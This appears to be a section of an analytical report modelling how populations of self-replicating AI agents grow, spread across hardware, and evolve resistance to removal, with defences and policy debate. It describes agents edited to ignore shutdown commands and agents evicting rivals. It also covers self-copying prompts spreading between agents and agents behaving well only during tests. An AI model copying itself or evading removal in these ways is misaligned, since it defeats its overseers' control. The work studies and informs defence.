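How quickly such a worm could become dangerous depends on how fast the whole population grows, how fast one variant's share of it grows, and how often new variants appear. These three rates are easy to confuse. If every agent doubles daily, the population grows about a thousandfold in ten days, but no variant's share increases. If ordinary agents decline by a tenth each day while the number of resistant agents holds steady, the resistant variant's share at first doubles about once a week, even though the population is shrinking.

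### Growth of the whole population

A population grows when its members add new ones faster than it loses old ones. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, write this for agents that work independently as

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

Here N is the number of active agents, τ is the length of one attempt to add more, and q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds. A successful attempt adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members during each period τ. N includes only agents that can help to add others, so it excludes a copied weight file that nobody has started.

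Dividing by τ gives a copying rate b and a removal rate d, both per agent per day. The population grows at the rate b − d and doubles every ln 2/(b − d) days. With b at 0.5 and d at 0.4, it doubles about every seven days, although each agent makes a copy every two days on average. Because growth depends only on the difference between the two rates, a small change in either can have a large effect. Raising b to 0.6 halves the doubling time, while raising d to 0.5 stops growth.

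### Why most new variants die out

Those rates are averages, which are a poor guide to what happens to a variant that starts as a single copy. If ordinary agents copy themselves at a rate of 0.45 per day and a new variant at 0.5, and both are removed at a rate of 0.4 per day, the variant grows twice as fast on average. But there is a 44 per cent chance that somebody removes its only copy before it copies itself.

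Let x be the chance that the lineage of one copy eventually dies out. Either removal comes first, with probability d/(b + d), or copying does, with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two agents, and the lineage dies out only if both of their lineages do, which has probability x². Therefore

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] x².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. If b is greater than d, the probability of extinction is d/b, so a single copy founds a lasting lineage with probability 1 − d/b. For the new variant this is 20 per cent, so it dies out 80 per cent of the time even though it is fitter than every variant around it.

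After 30 days, the variant's lineage has 20 members on average. In 79 per cent of cases it has died out, and the surviving lineages average 96 members. Anyone who judged the variant's usual growth rate by the size of a surviving lineage would therefore overestimate it.

If each copy's lineage has an 80 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that the lineages of 20 independent copies all die out is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. A harmful agent that someone releases on 20 machines is therefore much more likely to survive than one that arises by mutation in a single copy. The copies may not be independent, though, since a single security update could remove them all.

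A new variant is also less likely to establish itself in a crowded environment, where an ordinary agent on average only replaces itself. A variant whose copying rate is 10 per cent higher than its removal rate has a 9 per cent chance of lasting.

### How often new variants appear

The more copies a population makes, the more often new variants appear. If a population makes 5,000 copies a day and one copy in 100,000 carries a useful change, one such change appears about every 20 days. If each has a 20 per cent chance of becoming established, one lasting variant arises about every 100 days. A population making a million copies a day would produce two lasting variants a day. Waiting for a useful change can therefore delay a small population by months, but it hardly slows a large one.

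Unwanted behaviour can arise in the same way without any copying of agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models rogue behaviour that spreads between sessions (single runs of an agent) through the text they share, while the weights stay fixed. If a clean session has a probability p of turning rogue at each decision, and a group of agents makes M independent decisions, the chance of at least one rogue session is

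1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent over 100,000 decisions and 63 per cent over a million. In practice, decisions are rarely independent because agents share prompts and model versions, so failures may occur in clusters.

A variant can become widespread sooner if many agents acquire it at once. A copying mistake usually alters one agent, so the variant has to spread from a single copy. But when many copies of the same model encounter the same error message, they may all make the same repair, which is then already common before selection acts on it.

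### A takeover in numbers

Take a population of 10,000 agents with enough hosts and no removals. One agent doubles daily and the other 9,999 double every two days.

| Day | Ordinary agents | Fast variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 320,000 | 1,024 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 1.8 million | 33,000 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10 million | 1 million | 9% |
| 27 | 116 million | 134 million | 54% |

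The ratio of fast to ordinary agents doubles only every two days, because the ordinary agents are growing too. For the two kinds to be equal in number, the ratio has to rise from 1/9,999 to 1, which takes 2 × log₂ 9,999, or about 27 days. By then there are about 200 million agents. If 100 agents had made the same change on day 0, the variant would have reached half the population in about 13 days.

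There may not be 200 million suitable hosts. If there are only 2 million, roughly the number of devices in the Kimwolf botnet, the population fills them all on about day 15. By then the faster variant has grown from one copy to nearly 40,000, which is still only 2 per cent of the population.

After that, the fast variant can spread only to hosts that become free, unless it can displace a rival. The table compares three variants, assuming that owners clean 1 per cent of hosts each day and that the agents compete to reinfect them. Each variant starts at 2 per cent and differs from the ordinary agents in one respect.

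| The variant's advantage | Days until it holds half the hosts |
|---|---|
| Makes twice as many attempts to copy itself | 460 |
| Copies at the ordinary rate, but nobody can remove it | 390 |
| Copies at the ordinary rate, but every ten days each copy tries a random host and evicts any rival there | 39 |

While hosts were plentiful, doubling the copying rate made a huge difference to a variant's spread, and escaping a removal rate of 1 per cent a day would have had almost no effect. When hosts are full, escaping removal helps a variant slightly more than doubling its copying rate. Evicting rivals helps far more than either, because the variant no longer has to wait for owners to clean hosts. Mirai already did this by shutting down competing malware on the devices it infected.

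The example also shows why a variant's share of infected machines is a poor warning sign. On day 15, a survey of 50 infected machines would find one copy of the fast variant on average, and more than a third of such surveys would find none. But a variant that caused serious damage on 40,000 machines would be an emergency whatever its share.

### A million copies in 18 hours?

The Qwen3.6 agent that copied itself across four countries made its three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy kept running and copied itself at that pace, there would be a million copies after 20 doublings, or about 18 hours.

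The calculation treats a chain as a growing population. In a chain, each agent has to copy itself only once, but for a population to keep doubling, every copy, old or new, has to keep finding new machines. The calculation also uses the timing of a successful chain, although the same model copied itself in only 33 per cent of attempts. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and a third of them succeed, the population doubles about every 130 minutes and reaches a million copies in 43 hours instead of 18.

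The worm that Guan and colleagues released in Toronto is a better guide to growth, because its copies kept spreading in parallel. In seven days, it installed copies on an average of 20.4 machines, including small devices that borrowed a model from other machines. That is a little over four doublings, or one every 39 hours. At that rate, the worm would reach a million copies in about a month. Early growth was probably faster than this average, because uninfected machines became scarcer during the week.

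Both experiments also used only vulnerable machines. On the open internet, an agent would spend much of its time on machines it couldn't enter. If only one machine in ten had a weakness it could use, and a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, copying would be about ten times slower. Removal of copies would not slow down to match, so a population that grew on the test network might shrink on the open internet.

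### Finding enough hardware

Even if the break-ins worked, a million copies of Qwen3.6-27B would need enough computing power to run. In Palisade's tests, each copy had a data-centre processor to itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a network as large as Kimwolf, with over two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, which are powerful data-centre processors made by Nvidia.

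That works out at one H100's worth of computing power for every 50,000 devices. A million copies with an H100 each would need the computing power of 50 billion such devices, or several for every person on Earth. The million copies in the extrapolation could exist only if the agents gained access to an enormous number of data-centre machines.

Copies that run more slowly need less hardware. Zhou and Freeman's 15 television boxes ran one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B between them, so two million similar boxes could in principle hold about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens per second each, those copies would together write about 52,000 tokens per second, or 1,300 for each of the 40 H100s. The number of copies is therefore a very misleading measure of what such a population could do, because the whole network of 133,000 agents would have the thinking capacity of a few racks of servers.

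Estimates of how large an escaped population could become also depend on hardware. *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario from 2025, imagines escaped agents that match people at many tasks. A comment on the scenario puts the limit at "a few million instances at most", because the model is too large for more. Two later experiments weakened the assumption behind that limit. The Toronto worm showed that a small device can join an attack without holding a model, and the television boxes showed that weak devices can share one. Neither experiment used a model as capable as the one in the scenario, so they support a higher estimate for weaker agents but provide little evidence about how many strong ones could find hardware to run on.

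### Moving the weights

Each copy that has its own model also has to receive the weights. At 100 megabits per second, a 20-gigabyte file takes 27 minutes. The table gives transfer times for several sizes, assuming the transfer uses the whole connection.

| What the copy receives | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files of an OpenClaw agent | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | 0.004 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
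| Compressed Qwen3.8 27B | 5.9 gigabytes | 79 minutes | 8 minutes | 47 seconds |
| A model with 10 billion weights | 20 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 gigabytes | 12 hours | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| A weight file in Palisade's study, as Live Science gives its size | 119 gigabytes | 26 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |

At 100 megabits per second, transferring the weights of Qwen3.6-27B would by itself take longer than the 54 minutes a whole hop took in the chain. Agents could therefore spread at the chain's rate only between machines with fast connections. A parent that sends its weights to several new machines at once also has to split its bandwidth among them.

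Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download the model from a public site instead of carrying the weights with it. That would avoid the bottleneck, but the new machine would still need time to receive the file, and the site's owner could remove the model or block suspicious downloads.

Security experts objected when Palisade published its study that large transfers are also easy to notice. A million copies of a 20-gigabyte model would take 20 petabytes of traffic, whereas Slammer's 75,000 successful copies took about 28 megabytes. Home networks are monitored less than company networks, but Stanciuc reports that internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate.

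### Anthropic's estimate: days

Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator on household devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". In news reports, Stanciuc says each copy takes a day or more, while Digital Trends says the population doubles in roughly a day. The difference matters because reaching a million copies requires about 20 doublings, which would take 20 days at one day each and 60 days at three. If each copy takes a day to make and owners keep removing some of them, the population will take longer than a day to double.

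The estimate depends mainly on how slowly cheap hardware runs a model. At 0.39 tokens per second, the television boxes could write about 34,000 tokens a day. An agent that had to write 100,000 tokens of plans, commands and corrections to copy itself would need about three days. Nobody has measured how many tokens a small model would need, because none has completed a copy on such devices.

Unreliable devices could make the real time longer. Each of the 15 boxes held part of one model, which stops if a box drops out and no spare holds the same part. If each box had a 2 per cent chance per day of losing power or having the agent removed, all 15 would last one day in 74 per cent of cases and three days in only 40 per cent. A group would then often stop working before it had made a copy. Spare boxes would help, but each group would have to capture more boxes.

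Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September 2026 that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or sooner. A doubling time of three days doesn't rule this out, because a single copy would need only 63 days to reach two million devices if nothing slowed it down. The rest of the claim is more doubtful than the timing, because two million weak devices are far from the entire internet, and the growth would have to continue for two months while owners, providers and security companies responded. Zhou and Freeman's estimate is for the slow end of the range. According to Cybernews, they are uncertain whether replicating AI would resemble a "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a strong hacking model that breaches data centres at high speed, or a model that swindles people out of computing credits.

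### Learning from other copies

The inherited notes in Zhou and Freeman's test raised a small model's success rate from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. If the removal rate stays the same, a gain like this shortens the doubling time by a much larger factor than it raises the success rate. Suppose each agent makes one attempt per day and the removal rate is 0.4 per day. At 45 per cent success, the population grows at 0.05 per day and doubles every 14 days, while at 84 per cent it grows at 0.44 per day and doubles every 1.6 days. The chance that one copy founds a lasting lineage rises from 11 to 52 per cent.

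Agents that pool what they discover while they work could gain still more. In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, all N agents join one attempt to gain access to more computers, and a success lets each of them add κ agents on average. Their chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much additional agents help. Crawley and Tanaka derive this from a picture of hacking as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. More agents can search deeper, but each further level has many more branches, so the benefit of every additional agent shrinks.

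In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to replace its losses. With β at 0.035, the success rate reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents. A smaller population declines and a larger one grows, even though the individual agents are no better. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer in poisoned water than a goldfish alone.

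The figures below are calculated using their formula with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, values chosen for this report to give the same 20 per cent threshold. A round is the time one attempt takes.

| Agents | Chance of success | Growth rate per round | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5% | Shrinks |
| 463 | 20% | 0 | Holds steady |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1% | 65 rounds |
| 10,000 | 28% | 4.1% | 17 rounds |
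| 1,000,000 | 39% | 9.4% | 7 rounds |

If agents help each other this way, later growth would be faster than an early doubling time implied, until hosts ran short. The population would look safe in a test with 16 agents.

The result depends heavily on assuming that one successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the number already there. This might be true of a flaw that opens thousands of machines at once. If a break-in instead yields a fixed number of machines, a population of ten thousand agents gains no more from it than a population of a hundred, and losses eventually exceed additions. Larger populations may also attract more attention. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that scarcity and detection could change their equation, which they call a toy theory that makes no precise predictions.

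The threshold is also very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this task. In the same example, the threshold would be about 86 agents at β = 0.07 and 5,800 at β = 0.02. Crawley and Tanaka cite related evidence that success at reproducing software rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. They note that OpenAI's published hacking results stop at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

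### Smaller models and copies made of text

Smaller models shorten several steps because they take less time to send, run on more devices and generate text faster on each. At 100 megabits per second, the compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B would save more than an hour per copy. But it also scores lower on tests, and if that led to more failed attempts, they could take up more time than the compression saves.

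Palisade Research argues that each new generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap hardware, which would make containment much harder. Live Science reports that the success rate of Anthropic's best models in Palisade's tests rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. A lineage that is already spreading wouldn't improve automatically as new models come out, because its weights don't change. It would have to replace them with those of a better open model.

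An agent that rents its model has only text files to copy, so money or access usually limits how fast its population grows. A hypothetical agent might spend $10 a day on its model and need $20 to set up a copy. If it earned $11 a day, it could pay for a new copy every 20 days. If it earned $30, it could pay for one every day. If it earned $9, it would run out of money and disappear, however quickly it could send its files.

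Stolen access keys remove that limit until somebody cancels them. A thousand copies could start within minutes on one stolen account.

Self-copying prompts can spread even faster because they need no money of their own. Their speed depends on how often agents read one another's messages and how long each agent stays infected. Two kinds of agent can together sustain an infection that would die out in either kind alone. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* allows for this by giving each pair of types its own rate.

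Suppose an infected coding agent passes a prompt to an average of 0.5 other coding agents and 2 email agents, and an infected email agent passes it to an average of 0.4 coding agents and 0.1 other email agents. The reproduction number is below 1 in a group of only coding agents or only email agents, but it is about 1.2 in the mixed group, so the prompt spreads there. If a round of infection takes an hour, the number of infected agents doubles about every three and a half hours. A test that included only one kind of agent would miss this spread.

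### Access to data centres

Data centres would change the hardware calculation most. A single server with eight H100s has about a fifth of the computing power of the whole Kimwolf network, so breaking into one could give a replicator as much computing power as infecting 400,000 television boxes. The replicator could also run a far more capable model on that server than on any group of boxes, and could send Qwen3.6-27B to the next server in seven minutes at a gigabit per second.

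Not every new host would need such a server, since small devices can use a model running on another machine, as they did in Toronto. A few captured servers could therefore direct many household devices, and the variant could spread among those devices almost as fast as ordinary malware. However, the devices would stop receiving instructions if the servers went down.

The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. The processors there are expensive and their owners usually rent them out by the hour, so the owners have a strong reason to notice when an agent uses them without paying.

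## How defences change what survives

An owner who finds a stranger's agent running on an expensive processor will probably delete it. If all copies are equally easy to find, deletion only reduces their number. But if some copies are harder to find and pass this advantage on to their copies, every round of deletion raises their share of the population. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and insects to pesticides, in the same way. According to Baker's *Battling Evolution to Fight Antibiotic Resistance*, resistant bacteria typically appear within four years of a new antibiotic.

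### When removal acts as selection

Suppose a company has lost track of 1,000 agents, ten of which have had their instructions edited to ignore shutdown commands. The company sends the command and 990 agents stop. The edited agents were 1 per cent of the population and are now all of it. If they keep copying themselves, the command will be useless against the next thousand. If a power cut had instead destroyed nine-tenths of the agents at random, about 99 ordinary agents and one edited agent would have survived, and edited agents would still be about 1 per cent of the population.

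Survival by luck has no lasting effect either. An agent may last for months because the owner of its server is on holiday, but its copies on other servers are no harder to remove than those of other agents.

A defence that removes every copy leaves nothing for selection to act on. If a hundred agents depend on one access key, cancelling the key stops them all, whatever their notes contain. OpenAI came close to removing every copy of the spiral personas when it withdrew GPT-4o. A persona that worked equally well on any other model would have survived, so repeated withdrawals would favour personas that don't depend on a particular model.

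A population of self-copying AI agents may contain no copy that resists a control on reproduction, and may disappear before one arises. Two warnings about controlling AI are therefore too strong as general rules. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that unless control over reproduction is perfect, it will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape it. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the same research, concludes that evolving AI would be essentially impossible to control.

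### Evolutionary rescue

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population survives because a resistant variant appears before the population dies out. In an invented example, 100,000 agents copy themselves at a rate of 0.35 per day and defenders remove them at 0.45 per day. The population shrinks by about a tenth each day and would reach a single copy after about 115 days. One new copy in 100,000 is resistant, and defenders remove resistant copies at only 0.10 per day.

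A shrinking population still makes many copies. This one makes 0.35/0.10, or 3.5, copies for each net loss of one agent. By the time the ordinary agents have died out, they have made about 350,000 copies, of which 3.5 on average are resistant. Each resistant copy founds a lasting lineage with probability 1 − 0.10/0.35, or 71 per cent. The average number of lasting lineages is therefore 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻²·⁵, or about 92 per cent.

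In general, the chance of rescue is approximately

P = 1 − exp[−Nu × b/(d − b) × (1 − r/b)],

where N is the number of agents at the start, u the share of new copies that are resistant, b the copying rate, d the removal rate for ordinary agents and r the removal rate for resistant ones. The table shows how different defences change the result.

| Defence | Copies made before the ordinary agents die out | Chance that a resistant lineage takes hold |
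|---|---|---|
| Removal at 0.45 per day | 350,000 | 92% |
| Removal at 0.90 per day | 64,000 | 37% |
| Removal at 0.45 per day, and all agents copy at half speed | 64,000 | 24% |
| Removal at 0.45 per day, starting at 10,000 agents | 35,000 | 22% |
| Two independent methods of removal, 0.80 per day in total | 78,000 | Under 0.01% |

Doubling the removal rate helps because the population falls to a single agent in about three weeks, which leaves less time for a resistant copy to appear. Halving the copying rate helps even more because it also slows the spread of resistant agents. If defenders could reduce the copying rate below 0.10 per day, even the resistant agents would die out.

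The last row assumes that each method removes agents at 0.35 per day, that crashes and reinstallations remove another 0.10, and that evading each method takes a separate change. An agent that evades one method still disappears faster than it copies itself, so its lineage will probably die out before it acquires the other change. Doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis partly for this reason. The benefit of combining methods vanishes if one change defeats both, for example if an agent moves to a network where nobody uses either. The chance of rescue would then be 43 per cent, with only crashes and reinstallations removing agents.

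### How far to trust the model

The calculation assumes constant rates, agents that survive or fail independently, and resistant agents that copy themselves as fast as ordinary ones and never run out of hosts. It also assumes that all the agents are vulnerable at the start, which may be optimistic. A population that grew from one agent to 100,000 without losses and with the same error rate has a 63 per cent chance of having already produced a resistant copy. If one such copy is present at the start, doubling the removal rate lowers the chance of rescue only from 98 to 82 per cent.

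Nobody has measured how often an AI agent's copies become resistant to removal. The rate could be close to zero for agents that copy every file exactly and never edit anything, and far higher for agents that investigate why other copies keep disappearing. Many of these investigating agents might find the same way to resist removal at once, or read about it in another lineage's notes.

This rate is hard to estimate even for bacteria. Lilja, Allen and Waclaw (2026) tested a similar model on *E. coli* with three antibiotics in *Simple birth-death-mutation models predict some—but not all—aspects of the experimental evolution*. In their model, the drug immediately stops ordinary bacteria from dividing, so only mutants that already exist can rescue the population. The bacteria recovered in 22 of 23 experiments with rifampicin, 15 of 32 with ciprofloxacin and 3 of 24 with streptomycin. The simplest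 version of the model predicted too many recoveries for ciprofloxacin and streptomycin.

The researchers then started some cultures with a known share of resistant bacteria. The model predicted growth in these cultures well after a correction for the delayed effect of two of the drugs. Its errors came mainly from how it represented new mutations and the time they take to make a cell resistant. For streptomycin, the estimated mutation rate in the growing cultures was about seven times the estimate from a standard test. A forecast for AI agents would probably have the same weakness, because counting the copies of a known resistant variant is much easier than predicting how often new ones will arise.

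Some bacteria survive a drug by growing slowly or lying dormant, which biologists call persistence. In the model in *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution*, persistence helps individual resistance mutations avoid extinction, but populations with little persistence tend to end up more resistant. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a copy in a backup or on a computer that is switched off during a clean-up. Such a copy may be no harder to delete than any other, but it can restart the population after defenders stop looking.

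Fast removal can also help resistant copies spread if some already exist and hosts are scarce. Ordinary agents then occupy machines that resistant ones could use, and deleting the ordinary agents frees those machines. For the same reason, some medical researchers study treatments that keep an infection at a tolerable level rather than trying to eliminate it. For harmful agents, this approach would make sense only if the ordinary ones did little damage, and it would fail against a variant that evicts its rivals.

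### Proposals and how they would work

In the abstract of their original paper, reproduced by The Living Library, Müller and colleagues propose to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception and loss of control. These measures act on copying, inheritance and selection respectively.

Gating replication means requiring a person's approval before an AI system deploys itself or sets up its own hosting, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains. In the rescue calculation, this lowers the copying rate. Cloud companies' identity checks already have a similar effect, and the models that AISI tested in 2025 struggled to pass them. But an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't need an account or anyone's approval. If some agents rent servers and others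 break into machines, a gate on rented servers therefore favours those that break in.

Treating variants as genetic material means recording and reviewing where each adapter or merged model came from. Rana and Singh would extend the records to system prompts, memory, tools, the models that score an agent's behaviour during training, and deployment settings. They also want developers to sign each agent variant and be able to revoke it. A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, and it becomes invalid if even one character of the file changes. A host that checks signatures would refuse to run an agent that had edited its own code or any copy of a variant its developer had revoked.

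On hosts that check signatures, signing would prevent unapproved changes from spreading and make removal nearly complete. Signatures are harder to apply to memory, because an agent's notes may change every minute. A developer could sign the code and prompt and leave the notes unsigned, but the notes could still vary and carry harmful instructions from one copy to the next. Signatures also offer no protection on a hijacked machine that doesn't check them.

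Müller and colleagues want to change what selection rewards by using routine tests that penalise deception. Such tests also remove agents, so they may favour those that behave well only during testing, as happened with Charles Ofria's digital organisms. *Evolving AI* raises the same concern about isolating evolving systems until people have tested them, since a deceptive system might appear safe until its release.

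The objective tests and the cap on computing power that Harris recommends would also change which traits selection favours. Both depend on people controlling the computers, and he says they do "at least at the time of writing".

Anthropic's researchers also give advice on agents that people no longer control. Cybernews reports that they want to harden systems so that replicators spread less easily, and to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay". Blocking password-free access to cheap television boxes would slow every variant that relies on it, including those that are hard to remove. *Personality self-replicators* similarly urges organisations to plan for agents made of text files, which it predicts will be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

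Defenders can sometimes limit the damage without reducing the number of copies. Baker describes a medical version, in which researchers try to make bacteria less harmful without killing them. An internet provider might block the attack traffic from a hijacked television box while the agent stays on the device. If the block doesn't affect copying, variants that get around it gain no reproductive advantage. But an operator who wants working attacks may still select those variants, as Mirai's operators could have done.

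### Can control be complete, and at what price?

Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre. Such control is no longer possible for models that anyone can download. Alibaba, for example, can't recall the copies of Qwen3.6-27B that people have already saved, and that model copied itself in Palisade's tests. A central authority could still control later releases, large data centres and commercial cloud accounts.

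Such partial control would be useful. In the example, halving the copying rate reduced the chance of rescue from 92 to 24 per cent without controlling every copy. The benefit depends on how many other ways of spreading remain. A measure that agents can easily bypass may do little except favour the agents that bypass it.

Absolute control would also restrict much ordinary work. Many companies use software that automatically starts extra instances when customer demand rises and stops them when it falls. Requiring a person to approve each instance would make this impractical, so a workable rule would have to distinguish automatic scaling from an agent acquiring servers for itself. Licensing every modified model would burden the hobbyists and researchers who now adapt open models freely, and would give considerable power to whoever issued the licences.

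Boudry accepts some regulation but objects to precautionary rules that ignore such drawbacks. He points to several countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more. Müller and colleagues quote a version of the precautionary principle that covers only "cost-effective measures". But they argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should be based on the worst outcome experts consider possible.

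Boudry concedes that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. But Boudry still doubts whether experts in computing are good judges of what an AI system would want. That doubt hardly affects the case for securing cheap devices, because securing them would also stop ordinary botnets. It matters much more to the case for absolute control, which only a very serious threat could justify.

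### Rules on self-replication

The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the risks that need attention, but a preamble doesn't impose duties by itself. Rana and Singh also point to the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. They find that many current frameworks focus on factors such as a model's intended use, capabilities, human oversight and monitoring after release. They think these are still necessary but not enough to detect when a system has become a population of lasting, changeable agents.

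AI companies may have relaxed their own policies on self-replication. The website Live in the Future reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed self-replication from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and dropped its binding commitment to halt development if safety measures fell behind. It also reports that OpenAI now treats self-replication as a research topic, so a model that can copy itself could still go on sale. If so, neither company would hold back a model for this ability alone. Each policy covers only the company's own models, but most of the models that copied themselves in published tests were open models from other developers.

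### Whether it is too early to act

Although Boudry doesn't think uncontrolled evolution is close, he expects somebody to release a self-replicating agent eventually, by accident or on purpose. He thinks such an agent would be hard to eradicate but would lead to an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the others.

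Whether defenders could keep up depends on how quickly they respond. In the rescue example, a resistant copy's lineage grows at 0.25 per day. On average it has 12 members after ten days, 1,800 after 30 days and 3.3 million after 60, if there are enough hosts. Suppose defenders then find a new method that removes these agents at 0.45 per day, and one new copy in 100,000 can evade it. The chance of another rescue is about 4 per cent if they start using the method when there are 1,800 agents, but another rescue is almost certain if they start when there are 3.3 million.

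Boudry's comparison with antivirus software is therefore more reassuring if defenders can respond to each new variant within weeks. Conficker stopped adapting once its developers stopped working on it, but an agent that edits its own code might keep adapting without its developers.

Müller and colleagues don't want to wait until the danger is obvious. Alexander Fleming set a precedent in his 1945 Nobel lecture, when he warned of antibiotic resistance shortly after the first modern antibiotic became available. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) compares his warning with current concerns about AI. Fleming had firmer evidence, though. Doctors had reported resistance to penicillin even before its large-scale use began in 1942, according to Baker, while there is no confirmed case of an AI agent evolving resistance to removal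 outside a test.

Stewart also notes that people working on antibiotic resistance had more reliable feedback than those working on AI risk. Experiments could narrow that gap. Nobody tried to remove the Toronto worm during its seven-day releases. Repeating the releases on the same isolated network, with active defenders, could show whether copies made by the survivors are harder to remove and how often such copies arise.
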